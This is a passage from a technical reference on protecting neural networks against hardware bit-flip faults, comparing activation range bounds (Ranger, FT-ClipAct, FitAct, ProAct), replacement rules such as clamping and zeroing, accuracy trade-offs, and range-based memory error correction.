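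The errors need not be fully independent, but each must have a mean of zero given the earlier errors. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with suitable probabilities, guarantees this, but ordinary rounding does not. Beuzeville and colleagues do not assume this condition for the separate steps inside an activation function, since those steps depend on how the software computes the function.

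Activations satisfy the assumption much less well than rounding errors do. After ReLU they cannot be negative, so their mean is above zero, and its contribution to a sum of n terms grows in proportion to n. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) separates the mean from the random variation around it in a method that detects faults in matrix multiplication. For 4,096 terms with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the means add up to about 410, while the random part of the sum has a standard deviation of only 64 (calculated for this reference).

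Activations also depend on the same image, so many of them rise together. If each pair of 512 equally weighted inputs has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum is 163 times that of one input, instead of 22.6 times (calculated for this reference). Weights of mixed sign cancel some of this increase, but a trained neuron's largest sums occur when many inputs match the pattern it responds to. A √n limit on activations could therefore cut off the values that matter most. Measuring the sums directly avoids this problem because the measurements include the effect of the correlations.

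V-ABFT sets limits on rounding errors, where the approach is safer. It computes the sum of each row of a matrix product in two ways and treats a large difference as a fault. Rounding alone causes some difference, so the method needs a threshold. Gao and colleagues derive the threshold's formula from the means and variances of the matrices, but measure one constant. For new hardware, they recommend running 100,000 trials, taking the largest relative error and adding 20%.

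According to Gao and colleagues, worst-case thresholds are 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the actual differences. Their own thresholds were 7 to 20 times larger in 32-bit and 64-bit formats and 48 to 158 times larger in bfloat16. They saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration, and in bfloat16 their method detected every injected flip in the four highest exponent bits.

### Recorded ranges with a proven margin

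Designers often widen a measured range by an arbitrary amount, such as 10%. Cheng (2020) instead calculates the margin in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*. Cheng wanted to warn a self-driving system of inputs unlike its training data. On a laboratory race track, slight changes such as different lighting had set off too many false alarms, and widening the ranges with validation data had not solved the problem.

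An ordinary monitor records the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a chosen layer over the training examples. Cheng's monitor first replaces each neuron's value on each example with a range. The designer picks an earlier layer, or the input, and lets every number there change by up to Δ. Interval arithmetic then gives the lower and upper limits of each monitored neuron's range. The monitor keeps the smallest lower limit and the largest upper limit over all training examples.

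Cheng proves that this monitor never raises a warning for an input that, at the chosen earlier layer, is within Δ of a training example in every coordinate. If that layer is the input itself and Δ is small, this guarantee against false alarms does not cover nearly all new photographs, because they differ from every training image by more than Δ in at least one pixel.

Starting the calculation at a later layer helps because it leaves fewer layers to calculate. In the example layer with 512 inputs, changing every input by 0.01 shifts a sum by at most 0.2. If the change occurred ten layers earlier, growth of about ten times per layer would widen the range by more than 100 million, and the monitor would hardly ever give a warning (calculated for this reference).

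In the race-track test, the proven margin reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs. The monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice at roughly the same rate as before. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and found that some monitors with no false alarms raised few warnings of any kind.

The test did not include hardware faults, but the method could also provide upper and lower bounds for clamping. Small changes in lighting would then trigger fewer clamps, and a modest margin would barely affect the detection of a value near 10^38. However, at 30 images per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.125% means about one false alarm every 27 seconds (calculated for this reference), so an out-of-range value would still be weak evidence of a fault.

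## How tight a bound can be before accuracy suffers

Setting the bound at the largest observed activation did not reduce accuracy in any of the eight networks that Chen and colleagues tested. Tighter bounds give more protection but can reduce accuracy.

### The steering experiment

Chen and colleagues measured both effects on a version of Nvidia's steering network Dave that gives its angle in degrees. They set the bounds at four percentiles of the sampled activation values, where 100% is the observed maximum. These are the errors with no faults present (percentage changes calculated for this reference):

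| Bound | Root-mean-square error | Change | Mean deviation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.07 | – | 2.65 | – |
| 100% | 6.07 | 0% | 2.65 | 0% |
| 99.9% | 8.57 | +41% | 2.88 | +9% |
| 99% | 12.37 | +104% | 4.08 | +54% |
| 98% | 13.94 | +130% | 4.88 | +84% |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors affect it more than they affect the mean deviation.

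The 99.9% bound reduced the average SDC rate from 22.54% to 2.9%. Chen and colleagues report a "marginal accuracy loss", which fairly describes the 0.23-degree rise in mean deviation. But that description is hard to reconcile with the 41% rise in root-mean-square error, which means that the average squared error doubled.

The tighter bound must have added most of the error in a small share of the frames, which is why the two measures differ so much. If it had added 0.23 degrees to the error in every frame, the root-mean-square error would have risen only from 6.07 to about 6.17. An extra error of about 150 degrees in one frame out of 660 would produce both reported figures. Smaller errors in more frames, partly offset by slight improvements elsewhere, could also produce them (calculated for this reference). For a car, a few badly wrong angles are probably worse than a slight inaccuracy in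 every frame, so the root-mean-square error seems the more relevant measure.

Most of the drop in the SDC rate also came from having a bound at all. The 22.54% appears to be the rate of the unprotected network. With bounds at the observed maximum, the average rate over both steering networks fell from 23.76% to 2.49%, and the rate of the other network, Comma.ai, fell from 24.98% to 0.49%. This implies that Dave's rate fell from 22.54% to about 4.5%. Lowering the bound from 100% to 99.9% therefore accounted for only about 1.6 percentage points of the total drop of 19.6 (calculated for this reference), which is not much more than the measurements' error bars of up to 1.39 points.

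The tighter bound was more effective against the worst errors. The share of faults that moved the steering angle by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%.

### Why regression suffers more than classification

A steering network performs regression, so its output is a quantity and any change in it is an error. A classifier's answer changes only if a different class gets the highest score. Suppose clamping reduces a network's largest output by 20%. A classifier with top scores of 12 and 7 would then have 9.6 and 7 and give the same answer, but a steering network that should turn the wheel by 60 degrees would turn it by 48 (calculated for this reference).

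The clamps may also act most often in the frames where the car has to steer hardest. Most driving is nearly straight, so sharp turns contribute few of the sampled values. The experiment did not test whether sharp turns produce many of the largest activations, but this seems likely. If they do, a bound set at a percentile of the values from all frames would clamp activations in the turns and leave those on straight stretches unchanged.

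Chen and colleagues also flipped two to five bits at once in two classifiers and both steering networks, all with bounds set at the observed maximum. As the number of flips grew, the classifiers' SDC rate stayed roughly constant, averaging 0.87%, while the steering networks' rate increased, averaging 6.97%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the exactness that steering angles require. After clamping, each fault still leaves a small error, and a steering network passes more of these errors on to its output.

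They did not test lower percentiles on classifiers, so there is no direct comparison at 99.9%. Classifiers do lose accuracy when the bounds are low enough, because some images have two classes with nearly equal scores.

### FT-ClipAct's search for a threshold

For FT-ClipAct, which sets activations above a threshold to zero, Hoang and colleagues looked for the best threshold in each layer of two image classifiers. Their search works as follows:

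1. Profile the fault-free network and set each layer's threshold to the largest activation observed there.
2. Choose a layer and try several lower thresholds. For each one, inject faults into the weight memory at a series of fault rates and measure the accuracy.
3. Plot accuracy against fault rate and take the area under the curve as the threshold's score.
4. Narrow the search to the interval around the best score, repeat, and then go on to the next layer.

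Hoang and colleagues report the fault-free accuracy of the original networks but not of the clipped ones. Their clipped AlexNet reached 69.36% accuracy with faults present, compared with 72.8% for the original without faults. If faults do not improve accuracy, clipping alone lowered it by at most 3.4 percentage points (calculated for this reference).

Ahmadilivani (2025), in *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the search to three classifiers with two datasets each, and clean accuracy fell by 0.90 to 4.69 points. He attributes the losses to the small sample. He ran the search on only 1,000 images because it has to inject faults at every step, which is slow.

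The scoring rule may also have contributed. The area under the curve is roughly the average accuracy over the tested fault rates. Suppose one threshold gives accuracies of 90%, 88%, 80%, 50% and 20% as the fault rate rises from zero, and a lower one gives 87%, 86%, 82%, 62% and 30%. The search would choose the lower threshold because its average is higher, 69.4% against 65.6% (calculated for this reference), even though its accuracy without faults is three points lower. That choice is right only if the network will spend much of its time at the high fault rates.

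### Where the loss begins

*FitAct* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) varied the bound on the second layer of VGG16 at a fault rate of 10^−5. Lowering the bound raised accuracy under faults up to a point, beyond which fault-free accuracy began to drop sharply. Even the best setting left a large gap between accuracy with and without faults.

*Activation-Flexible ANN-to-SNN Conversion with Finite-State Markov Neurons* (2026) gives a likely reason, although it concerns energy use and not hardware faults. The paper converts ordinary networks into spiking ones, which communicate in discrete pulses, and counts how many operations the converted network needs to come within one percentage point of the target accuracy:

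| Cap on activations | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| None | 13,000 |
| 10 | 11,100 |
| 6 | 9,800 |
| 4 | 9,100 |
| 2 | 16,000 |
| 1 | never reached |

Caps of 4 and above mostly removed rare, very high activations. A cap of 1 also affected ordinary ones, since about 80% of the active units in the first layer exceeded it.

This turning point depends on the network, so a fixed number makes a poor bound. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025) tested a method that caps every activation at 6. ResNet18's clean accuracy fell from 85.72% to 77.00% and MnasNet's from 83.00% to 70.30%, while LeNet5 lost only about one point. The paper attributes MnasNet's loss to activations that vary more than those of the other networks. The method also swaps the order of batch normalisation and activation and then retrains the network, so the cap is not the only cause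 of these losses. MobileNetV2, which already had caps of 6, gained more than five points from the same method.

Retraining can also obscure the effect of a bound. In the same comparison, Adaptive Clipper retrained each network with bounded activation functions. Accuracy fell by 3.13 points for ResNet18 and 4.53 points for MobileNetV2, did not fall for LeNet5 or MnasNet, and rose by 5 points for SqueezeNet. Bounds set at the profiled maximum without retraining did not reduce accuracy on average.

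### One bound per layer, channel or neuron

A single bound for a whole layer has to accommodate the neuron with the largest activations. Ghavami and colleagues recorded the maximum of every neuron in VGG16's second layer and found that the maximums differed widely. If one neuron normally reaches 20 and another only 2, a shared bound of 20 lets the second neuron output ten times its normal maximum, while a shared bound of 2 distorts the first neuron's normal outputs above 2. Giving each neuron its own bound avoids both problems.

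A network can have millions of neurons, so FitAct learns the bounds by gradient descent, the method that also trains the weights. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in a bound would affect the output, and a sharp cutoff gives it no useful answer. Ghavami and colleagues therefore make the cutoff gradual. For a positive input x and a bound λ, the activation is in effect

x / (1 + e^(k(x − λ)))

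where k sets the steepness. (The paper prints x minus this expression, which would block small values and pass large ones, contrary to its own description.) With λ = 10 and k = 10, an input of 9.5 comes out as 9.44, an input of 10 as 5 and an input of 10.5 as 0.07 (calculated for this reference). A gradual cutoff thus also changes correct values just below the bound.

Training the bounds starts from each neuron's largest activation on the training data. The weights stay fixed while the program minimises

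ordinary training loss + (ζ / N) × (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_N²)

where N is the number of neurons. The second term pushes the bounds down, and the first pushes back once the network starts to make more mistakes. The constant ζ sets the balance between them. The designer also chooses how much clean accuracy the network may lose. For ResNet50 this took 21 minutes, compared with 340 minutes for training the network itself.

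At a fault rate of 3 × 10^−6, ResNet50 classified 84.81% of a set of small images correctly with FitAct and 52.47% with FT-ClipAct. VGG16 scored 90.28% and 61.63%, and Ranger gave almost no protection. This fault rate is extreme, equivalent to about 1,900 flipped bits at once in a network with 20 million 32-bit weights (calculated for this reference), whereas Ranger was designed assuming a single fault in a computation. The results favour FitAct for badly corrupted memory but provide little evidence about occasional soft errors.

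Ahmadilivani compared the clean accuracy of these methods with that of ProAct, a newer one that he developed with colleagues. The table gives the loss in percentage points on two sets of small images, with 10 and 100 classes:

| Network and classes | Maximum per layer | Maximum per neuron | FT-ClipAct, per layer | FitAct, per neuron | ProAct, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
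| AlexNet, 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.40 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| VGG-16, 10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16, 100 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.69 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50, 10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.69 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, 100 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Using one maximum per neuron instead of one per layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 points, which is surprisingly little. Ahmadilivani measured the maximums on only 3,000 images, and the bounds for ResNet-50 took up 12.23% as much memory as its parameters. If the network has about 23.5 million parameters, that is about 2.9 million bounds. By the 1/(n + 1) formula, as many as 960 correct values could exceed their bounds for every image processed without a fault (calculated for this reference). The classifier's answers hardly changed, so it evidently tolerates many scattered corrections.

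Lowering the bounds below the maximum reduced accuracy more. FitAct lost less accuracy than FT-ClipAct in all six cases, although the difference for VGG-16 with 10 classes was negligible. One possible reason is that FitAct sets a separate bound for each neuron. Another is that gradient descent can use the whole training set, whereas FT-ClipAct's search ran on 1,000 images.

Ghavami and colleagues found that giving every neuron its own bound also increased running time by up to 11.11% and memory use by up to 5.36%. Bit flips can corrupt the bounds themselves, and storing more bounds means more flips. A flip can make a bound too large to protect its neuron, or so small that the neuron's output stays near zero.

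ProAct reduces this memory overhead by giving each neuron its own bound only in the last hidden layer and using a single bound for each earlier layer. Ahmadilivani chose this arrangement after comparing the activations of a healthy and a faulty AlexNet. The activations looked similar in the early layers but differed more towards the end, where the errors had grown. For ResNet-50, the extra memory fell from 12.23% to 0.134%.

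ProAct also trains the bounds one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first. Ahmadilivani had found that FitAct, which trains all the bounds together, leaves many of them higher than necessary. ProAct's loss function penalises the bounded network for wrong answers, large bounds and any departure from the unbounded network's outputs, which helps to explain why its clean accuracy stays close to the original.

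ProAct also did better than the other two when faults were present. At a fault rate of 10^−6, ResNet-50's accuracy on the 10-class set fell, relative to the original fault-free network, by 1.42 points with ProAct, 1.53 with FitAct and 9.09 with FT-ClipAct. FT-ClipAct had lost 4.69 of its 9.09 points before any fault occurred. Ahmadilivani made this comparison at fault rates where ProAct's loss was small, below 5 points for the 10-class set and 10 points for the other, so it shows ProAct under favourable conditions. At higher rates, all the methods failed.

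In a convolutional network, one bound per channel is a natural compromise between one per layer and one per neuron. Neurons in the same channel apply the same weights at different places in the image, so their ranges should be more alike than those of neurons in different channels. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its 13 convolutional layers (calculated for this reference), far fewer than it has neurons. Ahmadilivani used each channel's recorded minimum and maximum in another protection method, which also computes the most vulnerable channels twice. With this method, AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16 kept their original accuracy.

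Bounds can be measured during training. In *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), each activation function records its largest output while the network learns to classify every pixel of a street scene. This avoids a separate profiling step. But the weights change during training, so the recorded maximum may come from an earlier state of the network and be looser than necessary.

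In 8-bit integer networks, by contrast, a bound at the observed maximum often has no effect, because these networks already clip every activation to a range measured on sample data. According to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), Ranger's bounds exactly matched the ends of that range in 91% of the activation layers tested. In those layers, a range check can add protection only if its bounds are tighter than the existing range, which may reduce accuracy.

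### When tightening pays

Whether a tighter bound is worthwhile depends on how often faults occur. Let c be the share of healthy inferences (runs of the network on one input) that the tighter bound turns from right to wrong, after subtracting any that it turns from wrong to right. Let s be the reduction in the SDC rate and p the share of inferences in which a fault occurs. Tightening reduces the total number of wrong answers if

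p × s > c, or p > c / s

If a tighter bound lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and reduces the rate of silent data corruption (SDC) per fault by 2 points, it reduces total errors only when faults occur in more than one inference in twenty (0.1 / 2 = 0.05). For a camera that delivers 30 images per second, that is more than 1.5 faults per second.

Real hardware fails far less often than that. Even the high estimate that Syed and colleagues quote, one failure every 1.5 hours, comes to one fault in 162,000 images. At this rate, the tighter bound would prevent one wrong answer every 75 hours and cause about 8,100 new ones in the same time (calculated for this reference).

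The requirement is stricter still for a network that often makes mistakes, because some faults occur when its answer would have been wrong anyway. SDC experiments, including those by Chen and colleagues, normally use inputs that the network handles correctly, so they leave out such cases. If the network is right 65% of the time, about as often as VGG16 on ImageNet, the saving falls to 1.3 points and faults must occur in one inference in 13 (calculated for this reference).

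A wrong answer caused by a fault may be worse than an ordinary one. An image that changes class because of a slightly low bound was probably a borderline case, whereas a fault can make the network classify a truck as a bird. If a fault-induced error is w times as harmful, the condition becomes p × s × w > c. In the camera example, w would have to exceed 8,100 (calculated for this reference). This argument is weaker for the steering network, where the tighter bound itself seems to have caused large errors. If it did add 150 degrees of error in one frame out of 660, while cutting the share of faults that cause errors above 120 degrees by 1.96 percentage points, it would prevent more large errors than it caused only if faults struck more than one frame in 13 (calculated for this reference).

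Safety standards can lead a designer to choose a tighter bound despite the loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which allows at most 10 failures in a billion hours of operation. If the designer counts only failures caused by hardware faults towards this limit, a tighter bound may help to meet it even while the total number of wrong answers rises. At 30 images per second, losing 0.1 percentage points of accuracy adds 108 wrong answers an hour (calculated for this reference), so the vehicle as a whole would hardly be safer.

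When faults are rare, ordinary accuracy tests are too small to show whether a tighter bound improves overall accuracy. If one image in 162,000 suffers a fault, and the tighter bound raises accuracy on those images by 2 percentage points, one extra mistake per 8.1 million fault-free images cancels the gain. Suppose a test on 50,000 images finds that the tighter bound spoils no correct answers. The designer can be 95% confident that it spoils fewer than about 3 in 50,000, or 0.006%. This result justifies the bound only if faults strike more than about one inference in 330 (calculated for this reference).

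### Faults that stay in the weights

The sum changes for faults in stored weights, because they persist from one inference to the next. In the formula, p becomes the share of inferences that run with a corrupted weight. If faults arrive at a rate of r per hour and the program reloads the weights every T hours, a fault stays for T/2 hours on average. As long as faults rarely overlap,

p ≈ r × T / 2

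With one weight fault every 1.5 hours, p reaches one in twenty when T is about 9 minutes. A system that reloads its weights only once a day would accumulate 16 faults by the end of the day and would run with at least one corrupted weight most of the time. A bound that lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 points but recovers 2 points under faults would then clearly be worthwhile. Reloading every minute would reduce p to one in 180, and the tighter bound would again do more harm than good. These figures were all calculated for this reference. Frequent reloading or memory with error correction may therefore be better than a tighter bound, as neither affects clean accuracy.

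Ahmadilivani explains that the high fault rates in the FT-ClipAct, FitAct and ProAct experiments represent faults accumulating in memory over time. In a network with 20 million 32-bit weights, a rate of 10^−6 means 640 flipped bits. At one fault every 1.5 hours, they would take 40 days to accumulate (calculated for this reference). Trained bounds can be worth the loss of a few tenths of a point of clean accuracy if a device runs for months without reloading its weights, or if its memory is defective or unreliable.

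Persistent faults also produce worse sequences of errors. A fault in a computation affects the network's output for one camera image, and the output for the next image, 33 milliseconds later, may be correct. A corrupted weight can cause the same mistake in one image after another, which gives the car no chance to recover, so a larger w is justified for preventing it.

Some bounds are too tight even under these conditions. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* also flipped single bits in ResNet18's weights, choosing only from the 13 highest of the 32 bits. The share of faults with critical effects was 9.87% without protection, 8.68% with Ranger and 3.52% with the method that caps activations at 6. Compared with Ranger, the cap lowered this share by 5.16 points but also lowered clean accuracy by 8.72 points. By the formula, the cap would be better than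 Ranger only if p exceeded 1.69, but a share cannot exceed 1. Ranger would therefore give more correct answers even if every inference ran with one such corrupted weight (calculated for this reference).

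## What happens to a value outside the bound, and which errors stay inside

A program that finds a value outside its bound has to replace it with another number. Ranger uses the nearest bound and FT-ClipAct uses zero. Geissler and colleagues compared these two rules with three others, two of which work on feature maps. A feature map is the grid of activations that one filter of a convolutional layer produces across the image.

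| Rule | Replacement for a value above the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Clamping | The upper bound |
| Zeroing | 0 |
| Rescaling | A value within the bounds, in proportion to the largest value in the same feature map |
| Bit inference | 0, 2 or the upper bound, depending on how far outside the value lies |
| Averaging | The average of the layer's healthy feature maps at the same position |

Rescaling preserves differences between faulty values. If the bounds are 0 and 10 and the smallest value in the map is 0, faulty values of 10^38 and 5 × 10^37 become 10 and 5. Averaging relies on a layer's feature maps being somewhat similar. It leaves out every map that contains an out-of-range value and uses zero if no maps remain.

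Bit inference, which Geissler and colleagues call Backflip, works backwards from the faulty value to the bit that probably flipped. In a 32-bit float, changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^128. The same change in the next exponent bit multiplies it by 2^64, and in the one after that by 2^32. The rule has three cases:

- Above the bound times 2^64, only the top bit can be responsible. The original was then below 2, and the rule sets the value to 0.
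- Between twice the bound and the bound times 2^64, several bits could be responsible, and the rule sets the value to 2.
- Between the bound and twice the bound, the original was probably large already, and the rule uses the bound.

With a bound of 45, the rule replaces 1.7 × 10^38 (originally 0.5) with 0, 5.5 × 10^19 (originally 3) with 2, and 80 (originally 40) with 45. The rule can guess poorly. For example, flipping a lower exponent bit turns 30 into 480, which the rule replaces with 2, although 45 would have been closer to 30 (calculated for this reference).

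### Zeroing beats clamping when weights are faulty

Geissler and colleagues tested the rules on three image classifiers that compute in 32-bit floats. They flipped only sign and exponent bits, which made the rates of silent data corruption (SDC) about four times as high as flips across all 32 bits would have. Each cell gives the SDC rate in percent with one fault and with ten:

| Fault in | Network | No protection | Clamping | Zeroing | Bit inference | Averaging | Rescaling |
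|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | ResNet-50 | 8.7 / 49.9 | 2.5 / 2.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Weights | VGG-16 | 11.8 / 65.0 | 8.3 / 53.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 9.0 |
| Weights | AlexNet | 10.9 / 62.4 | 5.0 / 54.9 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 21.1 |
| Activations | ResNet-50 | 4.7 / 37.2 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 3.8 | 0.3 / 16.1 |
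| Activations | VGG-16 | 5.0 / 40.4 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 0.2 / 8.2 |
| Activations | AlexNet | 3.8 / 31.9 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 16.4 | 1.0 / 24.2 |

Zeroing and bit inference reduced the SDC rate at least 38-fold in every case. Clamping was nearly as effective against activation faults but helped little against weight faults in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

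A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one corrupted weight can push a whole feature map out of range. In VGG-16's first layer, a map has 224 × 224 = 50,176 values. Clamping can set all of them to the highest value observed in that layer, which has the same effect on the next layer as an extremely strong feature covering the entire image. Zeroing them removes that filter's output but leaves the layer's other 63 filters working.

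Zero is usually also a better replacement than the bound for a single value. A top-bit flip produces a huge activation only if the original was below 2, so replacing the result with zero leaves an error of less than 2, while replacing it with VGG-16's highest bound, 360, leaves an error of more than 358 (calculated for this reference).

It is harder to explain why rescaling does poorly on activation faults. A lone faulty value is the largest in its map, so rescaling should set it to the bound, as clamping does.

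On traffic-camera images, Geissler and colleagues counted a mistake as safety-critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example by classifying a pedestrian as a car or a car as background. Ten weight faults caused such mistakes in 12.0% of cases without protection, 1.5% with clamping and 0.0% with zeroing. A single activation fault caused them in 2.2% of cases without protection and 0.0% with either clamping or zeroing.

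### Why zeroing failed in Ranger's test

Chen and colleagues rejected setting out-of-bound values to zero after a small experiment on VGG16, in which this produced wrong answers for 3 of 5 inputs. They attribute the errors to the drastic change in the values and to the effect of the zeros on later multiplications.

They do not say whether the experiment included faults, but they describe the result as a loss of accuracy in the original model, which suggests that it did not. In that case, the five inputs were almost certainly not chosen at random. Only 5 of 50,000 validation images exceeded a bound in the fault-free network, so five random images would have had a 0.05% chance of including even one of them. The inputs were probably those same five images, in which case zeroing made 3 answers in 50,000 wrong, or 0.006% (calculated for this reference).

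This interpretation would reconcile the two studies. Geissler and colleagues saw no healthy value out of range in their 1,000 ImageNet images, so their experiment could not show whether zeroing healthy values does harm. At a rate of 3 in 50,000, they would have needed about 17,000 images to expect one spoiled answer (calculated for this reference).

It also makes sense that zeroing harms these images. If the bound is 45 and a healthy activation reaches 46, clamping changes it by 1, while zeroing changes it by 46. Zeroing may well remove the strongest evidence for the image's class, because the activation is larger than any in the profile.

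If the experiment did include faults, the number format may have contributed. Chen and colleagues used fixed-point numbers, in which flipping a given bit changes any value by the same amount. A flip can turn 40 into 104, and replacing the 104 with a bound of 45 is then much better than replacing it with zero.

Which rule is better therefore depends on where faults occur and how long they last. For single activation faults in VGG-16, both rules reduced the SDC rate to 0.0%, so zeroing has no measurable gain to offset its 0.006% loss. For weight faults, zeroing lowers the rate by 8.3 points compared with clamping, or by about 2.3 points if all 32 bits are equally likely to flip. At 2.3 points, zeroing gives more correct answers than clamping when more than about one inference in 390 runs with a corrupted weight. With one weight fault a month, a program would exceed that level if it reloaded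 its weights less often than every 3.7 hours (calculated for this reference).

Bit inference could avoid the choice. It clamps values between the bound and twice the bound, where most healthy exceedances should lie, and replaces much larger values with 0 or 2. The comparison by Geissler and colleagues included no healthy out-of-range values, so this advantage remains untested.

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing out-of-range values with random numbers between zero and the bound. Across 1,000 injected faults, accuracy was the same as with clamping, although some of the wrong answers changed. They preferred clamping because it is predictable.

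### How well an out-of-range value indicates a harmful fault

Precision and recall describe how well a range check works as an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that accompany a wrong answer, and recall is the share of wrong answers that trigger an alarm. Geissler and colleagues measured both by flipping one of the 32 bits of a random number for each image, without correcting anything:

| Network | Fault in | Precision | Recall | Harmful faults due to the top exponent bit |
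|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Weights | 0.997 | 0.997 | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Activations | 0.980 | 1.000 | 96.1% |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 0.999 | 0.997 | 99.7% |
| VGG-16 | Activations | 0.820 | 1.000 | 39.7% |
| AlexNet | Weights | 1.000 | 0.989 | 99.5% |
| AlexNet | Activations | 0.913 | 0.994 | 24.5% |

The lower precision for activation faults in VGG-16 and AlexNet probably comes from their larger activations. Any number that is 2 or more has a 1 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit shrinks it, and only the lower exponent bits can enlarge it. Some of those flips multiply the value by only 4 or 16, which can push it past the bound without changing the network's answer.

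These precision figures apply only when every image has a fault. The rates used earlier were one fault in 162,000 images and one healthy out-of-range case in 10,000. Only about 2% of activation faults in VGG-16 pushed a value out of range, so at those rates healthy values would cause roughly 800 alarms for each one caused by a fault. Precision would fall from 0.82 to about 0.001 (calculated for this reference). Recall does not depend on how often faults occur, so it carries over better to these rates.

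### Errors that no range check sees

Whether a bound catches at least 99% of harmful bit flips depends on the number format. In 32-bit floats, harmful flips nearly always produce enormous values, but in Li and colleagues' float16 experiments, a fifth of the harmful values lay within the normal range.

Several kinds of error stay within bounds in any floating-point format. If the top exponent bit of a 30 flips from 1 to 0, the result is about 9 × 10^−38 (calculated for this reference), which is an ordinary activation value. The network loses a strong signal, but this error cannot be larger than the original signal. A flipped sign turns 5 into −5. A lower bound of 0 catches this after ReLU, but the bounds for a layer that normally produces negative values may not.

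Range checks also help little in the last layer, because the network's answer depends on the order of the scores. If the correct class has a score of 12 and a fault raises another class's score from 7 to 13, the answer is wrong even though 13 may be a normal score. Chen and colleagues found that clamping did not help there and left the last fully connected layer out of their fault injections. They recommend computing that layer twice, which adds little computation because the layer contains only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16.

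A simple bounds check misses the special value "not a number" because testing whether it is above the upper bound or below the lower one always returns false. Geissler and colleagues counted runs that produced this value or infinity separately from silent errors, since a program can easily test for both and repeat the run. With ten weight faults, range restriction reduced the share of such runs from 15% to 0.2% in ResNet-50, but the share stayed at 22% in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet.

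### Networks that compute in 8-bit integers

An 8-bit network already clips its activations to a measured range, which it divides into 256 values. Flipping the top bit moves a value by 128 steps, half the range, but never outside it, so bounds at the ends of the range can never detect an error.

Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work on 8-bit quantised networks because an 8-bit quantised format can cover about as wide a range as an ordinary 16-bit one. They tested it on a 16-bit fixed-point format with 14 integer bits, where it lowered the average silent data corruption (SDC) rate from 15.11% to 0.93%. But that format reaches into the thousands, so a faulty value can be far larger than typical activations. A calibrated 8-bit range ends at about the largest activation observed, which leaves almost no room for a faulty value to exceed the normal range.

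*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) used Ranger as a baseline for 8-bit networks exposed to radiation faults. Ranger's bounds followed the range of the 8-bit format, so it performed no better than clipping weights and activations to the ranges seen in training.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* tested Ranger against deliberate bit flips, counting an attack as successful if it reduced a network's accuracy to that of random guessing. As one would expect, Ranger did not change the success rate in any of the six convolutional networks tested, because in 91% of activation layers its bounds restricted values no further than the 8-bit range did. Corrupted values were already at one end of the range, so clamping left them there.

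The same study also tested a stricter version, with separate bounds for each channel on the output of every operation. The attack's success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5% in ResNet50 but stayed between 96.8% and 100% in the other five networks. Tighter ranges can therefore help somewhat, but they are no defence against deliberate bit flips, because an attacker can choose or repeat flips until the damage is large, while soft errors occur at random.

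### Ranges inside memory error correction

A range check compares each value with limits for a whole layer or channel. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) instead stores a little information about the range of each number. The method is for graphics memory, which typically has 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. With so few check bits, an ordinary error-correcting code can repair one flipped bit, or at most a small group, but a single defect in a memory chip may corrupt 32 bits at once.

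For a block of eight 32-bit numbers, RangeGuard works as follows:

1. When the processor writes the block, the memory controller assigns each number to one of 16 ranges, which takes 4 bits per number.
2. It computes 16 check bits from the eight range labels, using a Reed–Solomon code (a code that repairs groups of bits as units). It stores the numbers and the check bits and discards the labels.
3. When the processor reads the block, the controller derives the labels again from the numbers it finds and compares them with the check bits.
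4. If one or two labels are wrong, the code recovers the correct ones. The controller replaces each affected number with a typical value from its original range.

An error that leaves a number within its range passes through unchanged and uses none of the code's capacity. The method can therefore approximately repair two completely corrupted numbers, or 64 bits.

For 16-bit numbers, this version has four ranges. In the example that Ko and colleagues give for bfloat16, the ranges and replacements are:

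| Magnitude of the original number | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 and above | 8 |

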